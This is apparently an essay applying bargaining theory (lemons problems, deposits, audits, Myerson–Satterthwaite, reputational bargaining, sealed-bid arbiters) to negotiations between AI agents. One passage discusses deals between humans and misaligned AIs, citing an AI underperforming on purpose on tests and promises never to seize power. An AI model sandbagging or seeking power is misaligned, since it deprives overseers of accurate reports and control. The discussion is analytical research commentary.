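This does not contradict Wolitzky's theorem, which assumes that any signal can follow any claim. If an honest plan sometimes fails the inspection, even rarely, the arrangement fails as before. B would be sure that A is honest and ignore the failure, so A could safely add the component. B should therefore look for evidence that an honest plan could never produce, such as a test case in which the system sends out customer data. The audits by Sheshadri and colleagues do not show how often B could find such evidence, because every model they tested was concealing something and the investigator always had to make ten guesses.

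A zero-knowledge proof could in principle remove some of the noise by showing that a computation ran correctly without revealing the model or its inputs. But according to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), such proofs still require too much computation for language models with tens of billions of parameters. They also would not show that the computation's result was good for B.

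Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, describe a cheaper way to make test results trustworthy. The developer and the auditor send the encrypted model and the encrypted tests to a sealed area of a processor, which keeps its contents secret even from the machine's owner, so neither side has to show the other its model or tests. The processor runs the tests and signs the result, which goes into a public log. Their prototype required a small, compressed model and cost about 22 times as much as running a model on an ordinary graphics processor. They expect hardware that supports the method directly to reduce the cost to about five times. Everyone still has to trust the company that makes the secure hardware.

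A public log would give A and B the shared signal that deterrence requires. A would know when a plan had crossed the agreed line, and B could not quietly accept it. The log would not help in this way in a single deal, where it makes no difference whether A sees B's signal. Publishing a result also does not make it more accurate. Schnabl and colleagues tested general knowledge, summarisation and toxic replies, none of which would reveal that a design favours A. The developers would need a test of how the plan divides its benefits. The penalty for crossing the line would have to fall on A's developer, since A itself may be replaced before the next deal.

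## Proposals whose quality only the proposer knows

In Wolitzky's models the proposer chooses what to hide in its offer. Often, though, a plan's quality is already fixed and the proposer knows it better than the responder, so the responder can learn about the quality from the offer. If B is willing to sell a finished design for 40 units, A learns that the design is worth no more than 40 to B, and may conclude that it should not buy.

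The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 using the market for second-hand cars. Buyers who can't recognise a bad car (a "lemon") will pay only an average car's price. Owners of good cars then withdraw, which lowers the average quality and drives out the next-best cars too. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) applies this to AI agents that hire each other through public directories. In its example, an agent advertises that it can summarise contract clauses that say who compensates whom, but it runs on a cheap model that writes fluent legal prose and does not reliably keep track of the parties. The paper argues that current agent protocols include none of the usual remedies.

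### A design that A should never buy

Suppose B has a design that it could use alone to earn v units, where every value of v between 0 and 100 is equally likely. Only B knows v. A could earn 1.5v with the design, so a sale always creates value, 25 units on average.

If A offers a price p, B sells only if v is at most p. The designs B would sell at that price are worth p/2 to B on average, and therefore 0.75p to A. At a price of 60, for example, A gets a design worth 45 on average and loses 15. Since A loses, on average, a quarter of any price it pays, it should offer nothing, and B keeps a design that would have been worth more to A.

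Samuelson and Bazerman (1984), in *The winner's curse in bilateral negotiations*, studied this kind of deal by asking subjects to bid for an oil company. Thaler (1988), in *The Winner's Curse*, reports that over 90% of the subjects made an offer, and most offered between 50 and 75. They typically reasoned that the company was worth 50 to its owner on average and so 75 to them, which ignores what the owner's acceptance would reveal. Experience hardly helped in a later experiment, where 69 business students faced the problem 20 times with money at stake and only five learned to bid a dollar or less. An AI agent trained on human writing could easily make the same mistake.

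Ausubel, Cramton and Deneckere (2000) show in *Bargaining with Incomplete Information* that if the design is worth less than twice as much to A as to B, no voluntary protocol produces any trade, even with many rounds of offers. This is because B can always act as if its design were better than it is. If v is counted in whole units and A wants to buy designs worth 50 to B, any B with a worse design can imitate the owner of one worth 50. A therefore has to leave each of these 50 possible owners one more unit to remove the incentive to imitate. That costs A 50 units in total, while the sale of the design worth 50 creates a gain of only 25. If the design were worth twice as much to A as to B, the two amounts would be equal. A could then offer 100, B would always sell, and A would break even on average.

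### When a price has to prove quality

Trade is easier when even the worst design is clearly worth more to A than to B. Suppose a poor design is worth 0 to B and 30 to A, a good one is worth 60 to B and 90 to A, and one design in four is good. Both agents know that a sale creates 30 units of value in either case.

If A makes a single offer, it won't offer 60, because an average design is worth only 45 to it. It offers almost nothing, so B keeps the good designs and A gets the poor ones.

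If B makes the single offer, it can ask for 30 and be sure of a sale, since even a poor design is worth that much to A. To sell a good design, B must ask for at least 60, but if A always accepted such a price, a B with a poor design would ask for it too. A high price can therefore indicate quality only if asking for it is risky. In the equilibrium with the most agreement, a B with a good design asks for 90 and A accepts one time in three. A B with a poor design then expects 30 units whether it asks for 30 or 90, so it gains nothing by asking for the higher price. A refuses two out of three good designs, even though it can tell from the price that they are good.

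Durvasula and Roughgarden (2026), in *The Price of Anarchy in Markets for Lemons*, find a similar pattern when buyers and sellers also differ in how much they care about quality. In their first example, no buyer values the better item at more than 2. Many sellers of that item have to ask for about 1.96 to show that it is the better one, and only about 2% of buyers accept that price. The sellers would rather charge less, but a lower price would attract sellers of the worse item.

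Their second example suggests that a private test can reduce the gains from trade. The seller learns only whether an item's quality falls in the lowest part of the range, and the buyer learns nothing. In one equilibrium, buyers assume that anyone willing to sell at an affordable price has had bad news, so only sellers with bad news can sell. If the news is bad for a tenth of items, the agents realise less than 1% of the possible gains (calculated from the example), compared with 75% if the seller had no test. Other equilibria are much better, and Durvasula and Roughgarden prove that under fairly broad conditions the gains can shrink towards nothing only if the worst news is rare. Still, a developer that privately screens its designs for rare, serious faults might find that other developers suspect every design it offers.

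### Why delay survives short rounds

A might try to buy the good designs by starting with a low offer and raising it. Deneckere and Liang (2006), in *Bargaining with Interdependent Values*, studied this protocol, in which a buyer makes every offer to a seller who knows the quality. When it is impossible to trade every design without loss, they found bursts of agreement followed by long periods with almost no agreement. Ausubel and colleagues give formulas for a version with two qualities, which correspond to the poor and good designs above.

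When rounds are very short, A opens at 15 units, and two-thirds of the Bs with poor designs accept at once. A then slowly raises its offer to 60, with almost no sales until it reaches 60, when all the remaining Bs sell. By then, payoffs have shrunk to a quarter of their original value. If both agents discount at 10% a year and have no other reason to hurry, the wait lasts almost 14 years. If the only pressure is a 10% chance per hour that the talks collapse, the wait lasts about 13 hours, and the talks survive that long only a quarter of the time. Since half of all Bs wait, the talks then collapse without a deal in 37.5% of cases.

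Making the rounds shorter does not shorten the wait. A will pay 60 only when at least half of the remaining designs are good, because otherwise the average one is worth less than 60 to it. Most of the poor designs must therefore sell earlier and for less. But B won't accept 15 now for a poor design if it can get 60 a minute later, so the wait must be long enough to reduce the value of that later payment by three-quarters. Shorter rounds only fit more refused offers into the same wait. A has no reason to end the wait early, because it only breaks even when it pays 60. If at least half of the designs were good from the start, A could pay 60 immediately without expecting a loss, and the delay would disappear as rounds became shorter.

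The table compares how much of the 30 units the agents can expect to realise under different protocols.

| Protocol | Expected surplus |
|---|---|
| A makes repeated offers in very short rounds | 18.75 |
| A makes one offer | 22.5 |
| B makes one offer | 25 |
| Best possible protocol | 27 |

Repeated offers do worse than a single offer here, a possibility Deneckere and Liang also found. If A can make only one offer, the owners of poor designs have no reason to wait for a better one. The best possible protocol would let B choose between a certain sale at 36 units and a 60% chance of a sale at 60. A would lose 6 units on every poor design, so it would have to commit in advance or let a mediator run the protocol. No other protocol, including alternating offers, can do better while nobody can verify quality.

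Rational bargainers can also break off talks altogether even though both know that a deal would benefit them, as an example in *Bargaining With Common Values* (Vincent, 1989) shows.

### Paying by results

These losses arise because the agents must agree on a price before A knows the design's quality. They could instead agree that A will pay B a percentage of what A earns from the design. In the example where the design is worth v to B and 1.5v to A, any percentage between 67% and 100% benefits both agents, whatever the design's quality.

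Paying a percentage of earnings can bring back agreement on the first offer. The sale creates a surplus of 0.5v, and a percentage divides it in the same proportions for every v, so A can work out what B will accept without knowing v. With alternating offers and a 10% breakdown risk, A can offer 82.5% of its earnings, and B accepts. A then keeps 52.6% of the surplus, as in Rubinstein's game.

But B must later be able to see what A earned, and A keeps the accounts. If A understated its earnings by a fifth, B would do slightly worse than if it had kept the design. A also keeps only 17.5 of every 100 extra units it earns, so it would not spend 20 units on an improvement that brought in 100. Revenue may not reveal every fault, either. If the design leaked A's customer data, A might keep earning well for years before anyone noticed.

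### Carrying out the plan in stages

The agents could also test the design on a small scale first. In the example with poor and good designs, suppose A pays B 6 units to use a tenth of the design in a pilot, which is the least a B with a good design would accept. The tenth is worth 4.5 units to A on average, so A loses 1.5 on average, but it learns the quality before the agents bargain over the rest. The remaining nine-tenths will create 27 units whether the design is good or poor. If the pilot takes six months and both agents discount at 10% a year, the delay reduces the present value of those 27 units by about 1.3, far less than the agents would lose by bargaining without a pilot.

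This works only if the quality shows during the pilot and the rest of the plan resembles the part that A tested. A system that runs well for a thousand customers may fail with a million. B also risks that A will learn enough from the pilot to copy the design and do without B.

Stages are less reliable if the plan depends on B's future effort. By the last stage, A knows how good a finished design is, and B can no longer change it. But if B has promised to maintain the system, B has nothing left to lose in the last stage, so A should expect B to stop working then. B will foresee that A won't pay for the last stage, which weakens B's reason to work in the stage before, and so on back to the start.

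### Deposits

B could also back its claim with a deposit that it loses if the design turns out to be worse than it said. Suppose B gains G units by cheating and keeps them even if someone finds out. If the chance of detection is q, a deposit of D makes honesty at least as profitable when

qD ≥ G, or D ≥ G/q.

If cheating gains 20 units and the chance of detection is 0.1, the deposit must be at least 20/0.1 = 200 units, twice the whole surplus of A and B's original joint plan. If the chance of detection is 0.5, 40 units would be enough.

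A large enough deposit from B would remove A's reason to refuse good designs. Suppose A pays 75 for a good design and 15 for a poor one, which splits the surplus evenly in both cases. B would gain 60 by passing off a poor design as good, so if later tests detect half of the poor designs, B must deposit 120 to offset that gain. If B's design is good, B can make this deposit without expecting to lose anything, and A can accept B's first offer.

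False alarms make deposits more expensive. If an honest B loses its deposit with probability f, the condition becomes (q − f)D ≥ G. In the first example, a false-alarm rate of 2% raises the minimum deposit from 200 to 250 units, and an honest B loses 5 of them on average. At a discount rate of 10% a year, tying up 200 units in a deposit that earns no interest also costs B about 19 units a year. A small developer may not have 200 units to deposit.

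Whoever holds the deposit must be able to confirm a fault before the money goes back to B. A five-year deposit does nothing to deter B from hiding a fault that will appear in the sixth year. If A receives the forfeited money, A has a reason to invent faults.

### Third-party audits

An audit before the sale can settle the question if the auditor can measure what A cannot, and it need not be very precise. For the design worth between 0 and 100, suppose an auditor certifies only whether v is above 50. A certified design is worth 112.5 to A on average, and A's best offer is 100, which B always accepts. This one grade recovers three-quarters of the 25 units that the agents would otherwise lose on average. Adding a second grade for designs between 25 and 50 brings the total to 94%.

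The audit has to be accurate. If it wrongly certifies one in ten of the designs below 50, A's best offer falls to 90, and B refuses to sell the 20% of good designs worth more than that. If it wrongly certifies more than a quarter of the designs below 50, A should stop buying. The best tool in Sheshadri and colleagues' experiments had a 42% miss rate, so an audit with that rate would be useless here.

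B's developer might also approach several auditors and show A only the most favourable report. The agents could prevent this by choosing the auditor together and agreeing in advance that A will see the result whatever it is. That would also remove the suspicion that B is selling only the designs that failed a private test. If the auditor might leak B's design, sealed hardware like the hardware Schnabl and colleagues built could keep the design secret during the tests.

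### Promises that nobody can check soon

An audit cannot examine future conduct, and a deposit eventually has to be returned. Safety researchers faced a similar difficulty in 2026 when they discussed whether humans could make deals with misaligned AIs, whose goals differ from those their developers intended. These deals would be between humans and an AI, not between two developers' agents.

Humans can easily check some of what they might want from an AI in a deal. If an AI admits that it has been underperforming on purpose, it can prove this by doing much better on the same test. A promise to do its best at safety research is much harder to check, since humans may be unable to judge the work for months or years. A promise never to seize power is similarly hard to check.

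Doubts on both sides can prevent a deal that would benefit both. Suppose the AI would accept 40 units for work worth 100 to the humans, but each side thinks there is only a 50% chance that the other will deliver. The AI then wants a promise of at least 80 units, but the humans will pay no more than 50. If the humans could check the work before paying, they would pay up to 100, and a deal would be possible even if the AI still had its doubts.

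Two developers are in a better position than humans and a misaligned AI, because companies own assets they can deposit and courts can hold them to a contract. An AI has no legal right to property, so it has little to put at risk and little protection if the humans refuse to pay. But even between developers, a court can't enforce a promise about a design if nobody can tell whether the developer kept it. A and B would do well to base the price on qualities they can check within a year or two, and to pay little for assurances about the rest.

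## False statements about preferences, patience and resolve

Even if A and B could check everything about a plan, they could still lie about themselves. When A invented a customer who would pay 40 for its chips and B invented an offer of 70, they abandoned a plan worth 100. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, proved that in many cases no voluntary protocol can remove the reason to lie without losing some worthwhile deals.

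### Two secret fallbacks

Suppose each agent's fallback is equally likely to be any number between 0 and 100, and each agent knows only its own. The joint plan is worthwhile if the two fallbacks add up to less than 100. This happens half the time, and the expected surplus is 16.7 units if the agents carry out the plan in exactly those cases. This is the same problem that Myerson and Satterthwaite studied for the sale of a single object. Here, B sells its participation to A. B gives up its fallback by taking part, and A values B's participation at 100 minus A's own fallback.

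According to the theorem, no protocol can carry out the plan exactly when it is worthwhile if the following premises hold. The agents' fallbacks are independent, and each can take any value in a range. These ranges leave it uncertain whether the plan is worthwhile. Each agent cares only about its expected number of units and lies when that would increase it. Either agent can refuse to take part once it knows its own fallback, and no outsider adds money.

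The theorem covers every equilibrium of every bargaining game, including alternating offers. Myerson and Satterthwaite only need to consider protocols in which the agents honestly report their fallbacks to a mediator, because if the agents would lie in some other protocol, the mediator could ask for the truth and tell the same lies for them, with the same result.

An agent with a low fallback can always imitate one with a higher fallback. If A's fallback is 30 and it claims 31, it gets the terms meant for an agent with 31 but gives up one unit less when the plan goes ahead. In a protocol that carries out every worthwhile plan, the plan would go ahead 69% of the time. To keep A honest, the protocol must therefore let it expect at least 0.69 units more than an agent with a fallback of 31. Adding up these steps from a fallback of 100 down to 30 gives 24.5 units, the entire surplus that the plan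 creates on average when A's fallback is 30. The same argument applies to B, so it must expect the entire surplus too. Averaged over all possible fallbacks, the two agents together would need 33.3 units from a plan that creates 16.7, and an outsider would have to supply the difference.

Without that subsidy, the best protocol carries out the plan only if the surplus is at least 25 units, so agents with fallbacks of 40 and 45 would have to give up a surplus of 15. The protocol loses 44% of worthwhile deals this way, but the lost deals are those with the smallest surplus, so agents still secure about 84% of the possible surplus. A simple sealed-bid rule reaches this limit.

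| Protocol | When the plan goes ahead | Expected surplus |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal, but impossible without a subsidy | Any surplus | 16.7 |
| Best voluntary protocol | Surplus of at least 25 | 14.1 |
| Fixed even split, which each agent accepts or refuses | Both fallbacks below 50 | 12.5 |
| Platform that maximises its own profit | Surplus of at least 50 | 8.3 |

The fixed split does surprisingly well for a crude rule, and neither agent can gain by lying under it. According to McAfee's *The Gains from Trade Under Fixed Price Mechanisms* (2007), a fixed price can capture at least half of the possible gains when the seller's median cost is below the buyer's median value. For A and B, the condition is that their median fallbacks add up to less than 100. The last row shows why it matters who runs the protocol. By the formulas in Myerson and Satterthwaite's paper, a platform that both agents had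 to use would keep half of the 8.3 units.

The theorem does not cover every case, and developers could use the exceptions. If both agents know that neither fallback can exceed 50, they can always accept an even split. The agents could also accept the rules before they learn their fallbacks. Myerson and Satterthwaite note that earlier mechanisms by Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet produce every worthwhile trade without a subsidy, but that some traders would want to leave once they knew their own values. A framework contract signed in advance could keep agents from leaving.

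Attitudes to money also affect whether trade can be efficient. In *Efficient Bilateral Trade*, Garratt and Pycia (2014) drop the assumption that an extra unit of money is worth the same however much a trader has. In a later version, they find that fully efficient trade is possible if the traders are sufficiently averse to risk. Two agents that never lied could state their fallbacks and split the surplus, though a developer could still give an honest agent a false figure for its fallback.

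### Silence as evidence of patience

An agent can also gain by pretending to be patient. Suppose A discounts the future at 10% a year, and B at either 10% (impatient) or 1% (patient). With short rounds and no breakdown risk, B would get 50 units if A knew B was impatient and 90.9 if A knew B was patient. Since an impatient B would also claim to be patient, A has no reason to believe the claim, but it may learn something from how long B is willing to wait.

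Admati and Perry (1987), in *Strategic Delay in Bargaining*, let the bargainers choose how long to wait between offers, and found equilibria in which they delay to signal their strength. The same reasoning gives a rough estimate of how long B must stay silent to show that it is patient. If A will concede 90.9 units after a long enough silence, an impatient B will prefer 50 units now only if the silence must last about six years, because by then 90.9 units are worth only 50 to it. A patient B still values them at 85.6 after that delay, so it waits.

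Admati and Perry found that this delay persists even when agents can reply faster. The six years in the example depend on the discount rates, not the length of a round. A breakdown risk would shorten the silence, because it affects both kinds of B equally. If the talks had a 39% chance of collapsing within a year, a patient B would get only 54 units and could prove its patience in about 47 days. At the 10% chance per hour used earlier, the difference between the two kinds of B would be worth almost nothing, so B would have little reason to lie about its patience.

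Silence proves that B is patient only if A cannot interrupt it. After a few months of silence, A would begin to suspect that B was patient, and A might improve its offer. An impatient B would then have a reason to stay silent for those months too. A protocol with a short time limit for replies would remove this signal, though B might make hopeless counteroffers instead.

In *Strategic Delay in Bargaining with Two-Sided Uncertainty*, Cramton (1992) constructs an equilibrium for bargaining in which both sides have private information. Bargainers that expect large gains concede earlier, and the two sides eventually make every worthwhile trade. This is consistent with Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem because the bargainers lose part of the surplus to delay.

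In other models of unknown patience, the players agree quickly. Rubinstein (1985), in *A Bargaining Model with Incomplete Information About Time Preferences*, studied alternating offers in which the first player does not know which of two types of opponent it faces. The class of equilibria he considers typically contains only one, which depends on the first player's initial belief about the other. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (2015), in *One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining*, add a small chance that a player never changes its opening demand. The players then very probably agree almost at once, and the uninformed one gets what it would have got from an opponent it knew to be patient. In the example, A would settle for about 9 units even if B were impatient, so B would benefit from A's doubt without having to prove anything.

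It is hard to say which prediction fits AI agents better. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti point out that early models of bargaining with private information had a vast number of equilibria, even when only one side was uncertain. The prediction therefore depends on how the agents interpret unexpected moves, and agents from different developers may have learned to interpret them differently.

### When only one agent has a secret

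The case for quick agreement is stronger when the secret is how much one agent needs to be paid. Suppose A wants B to supply a component worth 100 units to A. Supplying it costs B either 10 or 60, with equal probability, and only B knows which.

If A can make only one offer, it should offer B 10 units. B accepts half the time, so A expects 45 units, compared with 40 if it offered 60. But half of the deals fail, although all of them would have been worthwhile.

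If A can keep making offers, it cannot commit to offering 10. After a refusal, it would conclude that B's cost is probably 60 and raise its offer, so even a B with a cost of 10 would refuse and wait for the higher offer. When each round of waiting reduces payoffs by 1%, A should offer 59.5 and then 60. A B with the low cost accepts the first offer, because the extra half unit isn't worth the wait, and a B with the high cost accepts the second. As rounds become shorter, the first offer approaches 60 and the delay disappears. The agents then get nearly all of the expected surplus of 65 units, compared with 45 when A could make only one offer, but A's own expected payoff falls from 45 to about 40.

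Economists call this the Coase conjecture, after Ronald Coase, who argued in 1972 that a monopolist selling durable goods competes with its own future prices. Faruk Gul, Hugo Sonnenschein and Robert Wilson proved a version of it in 1986. *Bargaining and Reputation* (Abreu and Gul, 2000) states the result for a seller whose value is known and a buyer whose value is higher but secret. The two agree almost immediately, at the lowest value the buyer might have. In the example the roles are reversed, so the price is the highest cost B might have.

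Several conditions have to hold. Only one agent can have a secret, and the secret must not affect what the deal is worth to the other agent. Here, the component is worth 100 to A whatever it costs B. When B instead knew the quality of a design that A wanted to buy, repeated offers caused long delays because A risked paying 60 for something worth less. The deal must also be clearly worthwhile whatever B's cost is. If that cost could come arbitrarily close to 100, strategies that react to the history of the talks could support many other outcomes. Offers must be frequent, and the uninformed agent must be unable to commit to a final one. In the basic version, the uninformed agent also makes all the offers. Abreu and Gul warn that once the informed agent can make offers too, there are again many equilibria, because its offers may reveal its secret.

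Bo An's *Automated Negotiation for Complex Multi-Agent Resource Allocation* (2010) presents an algorithm that computes equilibrium strategies for alternating offers with a deadline when one agent's reservation price is uncertain. At least one equilibrium without randomised strategies existed in 99.7% of the simulated scenarios. Agents that used the equilibrium strategies did better than agents that followed rules of thumb.

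### When either agent may be stubborn

In 1991 Roger Myerson applied the logic of the Coase conjecture to lies about resolve. Suppose A knows that B is flexible, but B thinks there is a 1% chance that A will never accept less than 60 units. Even if A is flexible, it has an incentive to pretend that it won't accept less. If offers are frequent, B agrees to give A the 60 units almost immediately, however small the chance that A really is stubborn.

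Abreu and Gul found a much less favourable result when both agents might be stubborn. Suppose each demands 60 of the 100 units, discounts at a rate of 0.05 per unit of time and is stubborn with probability 0.01. A flexible agent can concede and take 40, but it would rather get 60 by waiting for the other to concede, so the negotiation becomes a war of attrition.

A loses 0.05 × 40 = 2 units per unit of time by putting off its own concession. It gains 60 − 40 = 20 units if B concedes first. These effects balance if B concedes at a rate of 2/20 = 0.1, and by symmetry A must concede at the same rate. The chance that A is still holding out at time t is therefore e^(−0.1t). Only flexible agents ever concede, so by the time this chance has fallen to 0.01, an agent that is still holding out must be stubborn. This happens at

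T = ln(100)/0.1 ≈ 46 units of time.

Most negotiations end much sooner, after about five units of time on average. If both agents are stubborn, which happens once in 10,000 negotiations, they never agree.

A flexible agent is always willing to concede at once, so it can expect no more than the 40 units it would get by doing so. Together the two agents expect about 80 units, and the war of attrition wastes the other 20. They can lose this much even if both are flexible, because neither can prove that it is flexible without conceding.

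A risk of breakdown does not help. If talks collapse at rate h and both agents then get nothing, h adds to the discount rate. The agents concede faster, but each still expects only what it could get by conceding immediately. The table follows from Abreu and Gul's formulas.

| Breakdown rate h | Each agent's concession rate | Longest delay before a concession | Chance that the talks collapse | Units wasted |
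|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 46 | almost 0% | 20 |
| 0.05 | 0.2 | 23 | 11% | 20 |
| 0.45 | 1 | 4.6 | 18% | 20 |
| 0.95 | 2 | 2.3 | 19% | 20 |

In Rubinstein's game, the risk of breakdown causes no loss because the first offer is acceptable. Here it only replaces losses from delay with losses from failed talks. The waste equals the amount by which the two demands together exceed 100, so lower demands would reduce it. If both agents demanded 51, they would waste only about 2 units.

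Competition gives them some reason to ask for less. If B demands 55 while A still demands 60, B can build a reputation for stubbornness faster than A can. In equilibrium, A must concede immediately about 40% of the time. B then expects 46 units and A expects 45, up from 40 each, and the waste falls to 9. It falls further as stubborn agents become rarer, because A concedes immediately more often. Abreu and Gul prove that the waste disappears in the limit, except in special cases such as exact symmetry. If stubborn agents might make almost any demand, the flexible ones end up dividing the surplus according to their patience, as in Rubinstein's game.

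The convergence can be slow. With demands of 60 and 55, the agents would still waste about 3 units even if only one in a million were stubborn. Exact symmetry may also be more common among AI agents than among people, since two developers could base their agents on the same model and give them similar instructions.

The developers also influence how common stubborn agents are. Suppose 5% of the agents from A's developer are stubborn and only 1% from B's, with both sides demanding 60. B then concedes immediately in 80% of negotiations, so A expects 56 units and B expects 40. Being stubborn reduces an agent's average payoff by less than a tenth of a unit if it comes from A's developer and less than half a unit if it comes from B's, because stubborn agents rarely meet each other. B's developer would want to make more of its agents stubborn, and if both developers reached 5%, the agents would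 again waste 20 units.

Abreu and Gul's model could make protocols easier to design because, when agents can make frequent offers, the exact sequence of offers hardly matters after they have announced their demands. In Rubinstein's game, the sequence matters a lot. If B takes two seconds to prepare a counteroffer and A takes one, and they are otherwise alike, B gets only about a third of the surplus. Such differences in speed stop mattering in Abreu and Gul's model when both agents reply quickly.

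The result changes if one agent can end the talks deliberately. *'Take it or Leave it' Offers* considers a negotiator that threatens to leave unless the other side accepts its demand. The other side cannot be sure that the threat is a bluff, because some negotiators have to carry it out. The threat makes the agreement unique and efficient but gives more bargaining power to the negotiator that controls the deadline. The developers of A and B might therefore each want their own agent to be the only one that can end the talks.

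Some evidence suggests that people bluff as the theory predicts. In laboratory experiments based on Abreu and Gul's model, Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015, *Bargaining and reputation*) found that subjects imitated the stubborn types the experimenters had introduced, though some subjects opened with accommodating demands.

### Negotiating over whole packages

Most real agreements have many parts, which can make private information less of a problem. *A Theory of Efficient Negotiations* (Jackson, Sonnenschein and Xing, 2016) starts from a case like the following, but with rugs. B can supply A with four components. Two cost B nothing and two cost it 8 units each. Of the same four, two are worth 2 units each to A and two are worth 10 each. Each combination of cost and value occurs exactly once, but neither agent knows the other's cost or value for any particular component.

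The agents should trade every component except the one that costs B 8 and is worth only 2 to A. This creates a surplus of 14 units, which both know in advance. If they bargain over each component separately, no equilibrium is efficient. To be sure of selling its two costless components immediately, B would have to charge at most 2 for each. But one of them is worth 10 to A, so B will try a higher price first.

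If the agents can put a price on every possible package, every equilibrium is efficient. B can price each package at B's cost plus the same fixed margin. A keeps whatever the package is worth to it above that price, so it picks the package with the largest surplus. If each round of waiting reduces the value of a deal by 10%, B can ask for a margin of about 7.4 units, and A then buys the three worthwhile components for 15.4. B gains nothing by overstating its costs, because A knows how large the surplus should be and would reject a list of prices that left it too little.

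The method depends on the agents knowing the total surplus. This is more realistic for a plan with many independent parts, because high and low values tend to cancel out. If each component's cost and value were random, the surplus would typically differ from its average by about 55% for four components, 11% for 100 and 1% for 10,000. Jackson and colleagues extend their result to totals that the agents know only approximately, but they must assume that agents sometimes make small mistakes. Without this assumption, even slight uncertainty can allow many inefficient equilibria.

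They suggest package deals may help explain why strikes are so rare. In the United States, strikes took up no more than half a percent of working time in any year between 1948 and 2005, although employers and unions know little about how much the other side values each part of a contract.

A and B would do better to negotiate a single price for a complete design than to negotiate hosting, data and maintenance separately. With 100 yes-or-no choices, B could not list a price for every version of the design, but it could state a formula if its costs simply add up. Pricing the whole design together fails if one hidden fact affects the value of every component. For example, a chip shortage could make every component more valuable to A, and adding more components would not make the total easier to predict. It also would not reveal whether A really has another customer.

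### Refusing unfair offers some of the time

AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky proposed a policy for agents that disagree about what is fair. An agent should accept an unfair offer with a probability just low enough that the proposer would have done better by making a fair one. If B considers an even split of 100 units fair and A offers it 40, B accepts with a probability slightly below 50/60, or 83%. A then expects just under 50 units, so it gains nothing by asking for 60.

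Yudkowsky's policy lets more deals go through than refusing every unfair offer would. For example, the cautious B from earlier has a rule that gives A 61.8 units, while A's rule gives A 66.7. B accepts A's proposal with a probability just below 61.8/66.7, or about 93%. The agents therefore usually reach a deal, and A still has no reason to adopt a rule that favours it more.

The policy requires a commitment from B, because once A has offered 40 units, B would do better to always accept. A must believe that B will sometimes refuse anyway. A single refusal is weak evidence of this commitment, since B may have been holding out for more.

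Another problem is that B must know how much A gains from each deal. Suppose B believes that A has no fallback, but A can actually earn 20 units elsewhere. Compared with no deal, A then gains 30 units from an even split and 40 from a 60–40 split. If B accepts the 60–40 split with 83% probability, A's expected gain from proposing it is about 33 units, so A prefers to make the offer that B wanted to deter. To deter it, B would have to accept with a probability below 30/40, or 75%.

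A can also use the policy against B by lying. If B believes that the invented customer exists and would pay 40 for A's chips, B considers it fair for A to get 70 units and is certain to accept.

Defenders of the policy reply that B can choose its probabilities based on what it believes about A, without knowing A's preferences exactly. If B thinks A's fallback could be either 0 or 20, it can accept the 60–40 split slightly less than 75% of the time and deter both kinds of A from offering it. But if A makes that offer anyway, perhaps because it has a different idea of fairness, B will refuse more often than it needed to. Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem also implies that, whatever probabilities B chooses, the agents will miss some worthwhile deals as long as they have secret fallbacks of the kind the theorem describes and lie when it benefits them.

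False statements would be less of a problem if agents could read each other's minds, but A's developer might then change what A wants instead of having it lie. The developer could train A to care so much about getting 60 units that A would sincerely prefer no deal to 50. B would then have no lie to detect, and would have to bargain with A as if A had its developer's preferences, which might still be secret.

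## Sealed bids, mediators and readable commitments

Instead of alternating offers, A and B could submit sealed bids, give their positions to a mediator, or show each other the programs that will negotiate for them. How much each of these helps depends on what the responder cannot check, which may be the other agent's preferences, the content of the plan, or whether the other agent will do its part.

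### Splitting the difference

*A Deterministic Arbiter for Transactions in an Agentic Marketplace* (2026) describes a simple sealed-bid protocol that the IT company Cognizant built as a demonstration. AI agents search for and compare products, but an ordinary program, the arbiter, sets the price. It receives the highest price the buyer would pay and the lowest price the seller would accept, and keeps each limit hidden from the other side. If the buyer's limit is at least as high as the seller's, the price is the midpoint between them. Otherwise there is no deal.

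Suppose the seller of a holiday package has a floor of $910 and the buyer has a ceiling of $1,000. Under Nash's rule, the arbiter sets the price at $955, and each side gains $45. If only the buyer lies, giving a ceiling of $920, the price falls to $915 and the buyer saves an extra $40. If only the seller lies, giving a floor of $990, the price rises to $995 and the seller gains an extra $40. If both tell these lies, the arbiter finds no overlap, and they lose a deal worth $90 to them in total.

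Cognizant doesn't let the agents fill in the limits, partly because it considers language models too kind and trusting. The people or companies behind the agents can still supply false numbers, and Cognizant acknowledges that it has no safeguard against this. The price can also reveal the other side's limit. A seller whose floor was $910 can work out from a price of $955 that the buyer would have paid up to $1,000, and can ask for almost that much next time.

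Kalyan Chatterjee and William Samuelson calculated in 1983 how far rational bidders would depart from the truth under this rule. Suppose each side's limit is equally likely to be anywhere between $900 and $1,000, and neither knows the other's. Let v be the buyer's limit and c the seller's, both in dollars above 900. In their equilibrium, the buyer's bid b and the seller's ask s, also in dollars above 900, are

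b = (2v + 25)/3 and s = (2c + 75)/3.

The sellers' asks are then spread evenly between 25 and about 92. If the buyer raises its bid by one dollar, it can trade with a few more sellers, and each extra deal is worth v − b to it. But for every seller it gains, it pays half a dollar more to each of the b − 25 sellers it would have traded with anyway. At the best bid, the gain equals the loss, so v − b = (b − 25)/2, which gives the formula above. The seller's calculation is the same with the roles reversed.

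In the example, the buyer bids $975 and the seller asks for about $932. The price is about $953, almost the same as if both had been honest. But the two sides trade only if the buyer's ceiling exceeds the seller's floor by at least $25, so they lose deals with a smaller surplus. If the ceiling is $960 and the floor is $940, the buyer bids about $948, the seller asks for about $952, and they miss a deal worth $20 because the bid is below the asking price.

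Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem implies that no voluntary protocol can do better on average in this case, but the same rule also has much worse equilibria. In one, the seller always asks for $1,000 and the buyer always bids $900, so they never trade, and neither can gain by changing only its own bid. The arbiter could make honest bids optimal by charging the buyer the seller's floor and paying the seller the buyer's ceiling, since neither could then get a better price by lying. In the example, however, the arbiter would collect $910 and pay out $1,000, so someone would have to cover the $90 difference.

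A sealed bid should at least produce a quick answer, provided the arbiter refuses to reopen failed talks. A buyer that could try again would start with a low ceiling and raise it step by step, returning the agents to repeated offers and the delay they can cause.

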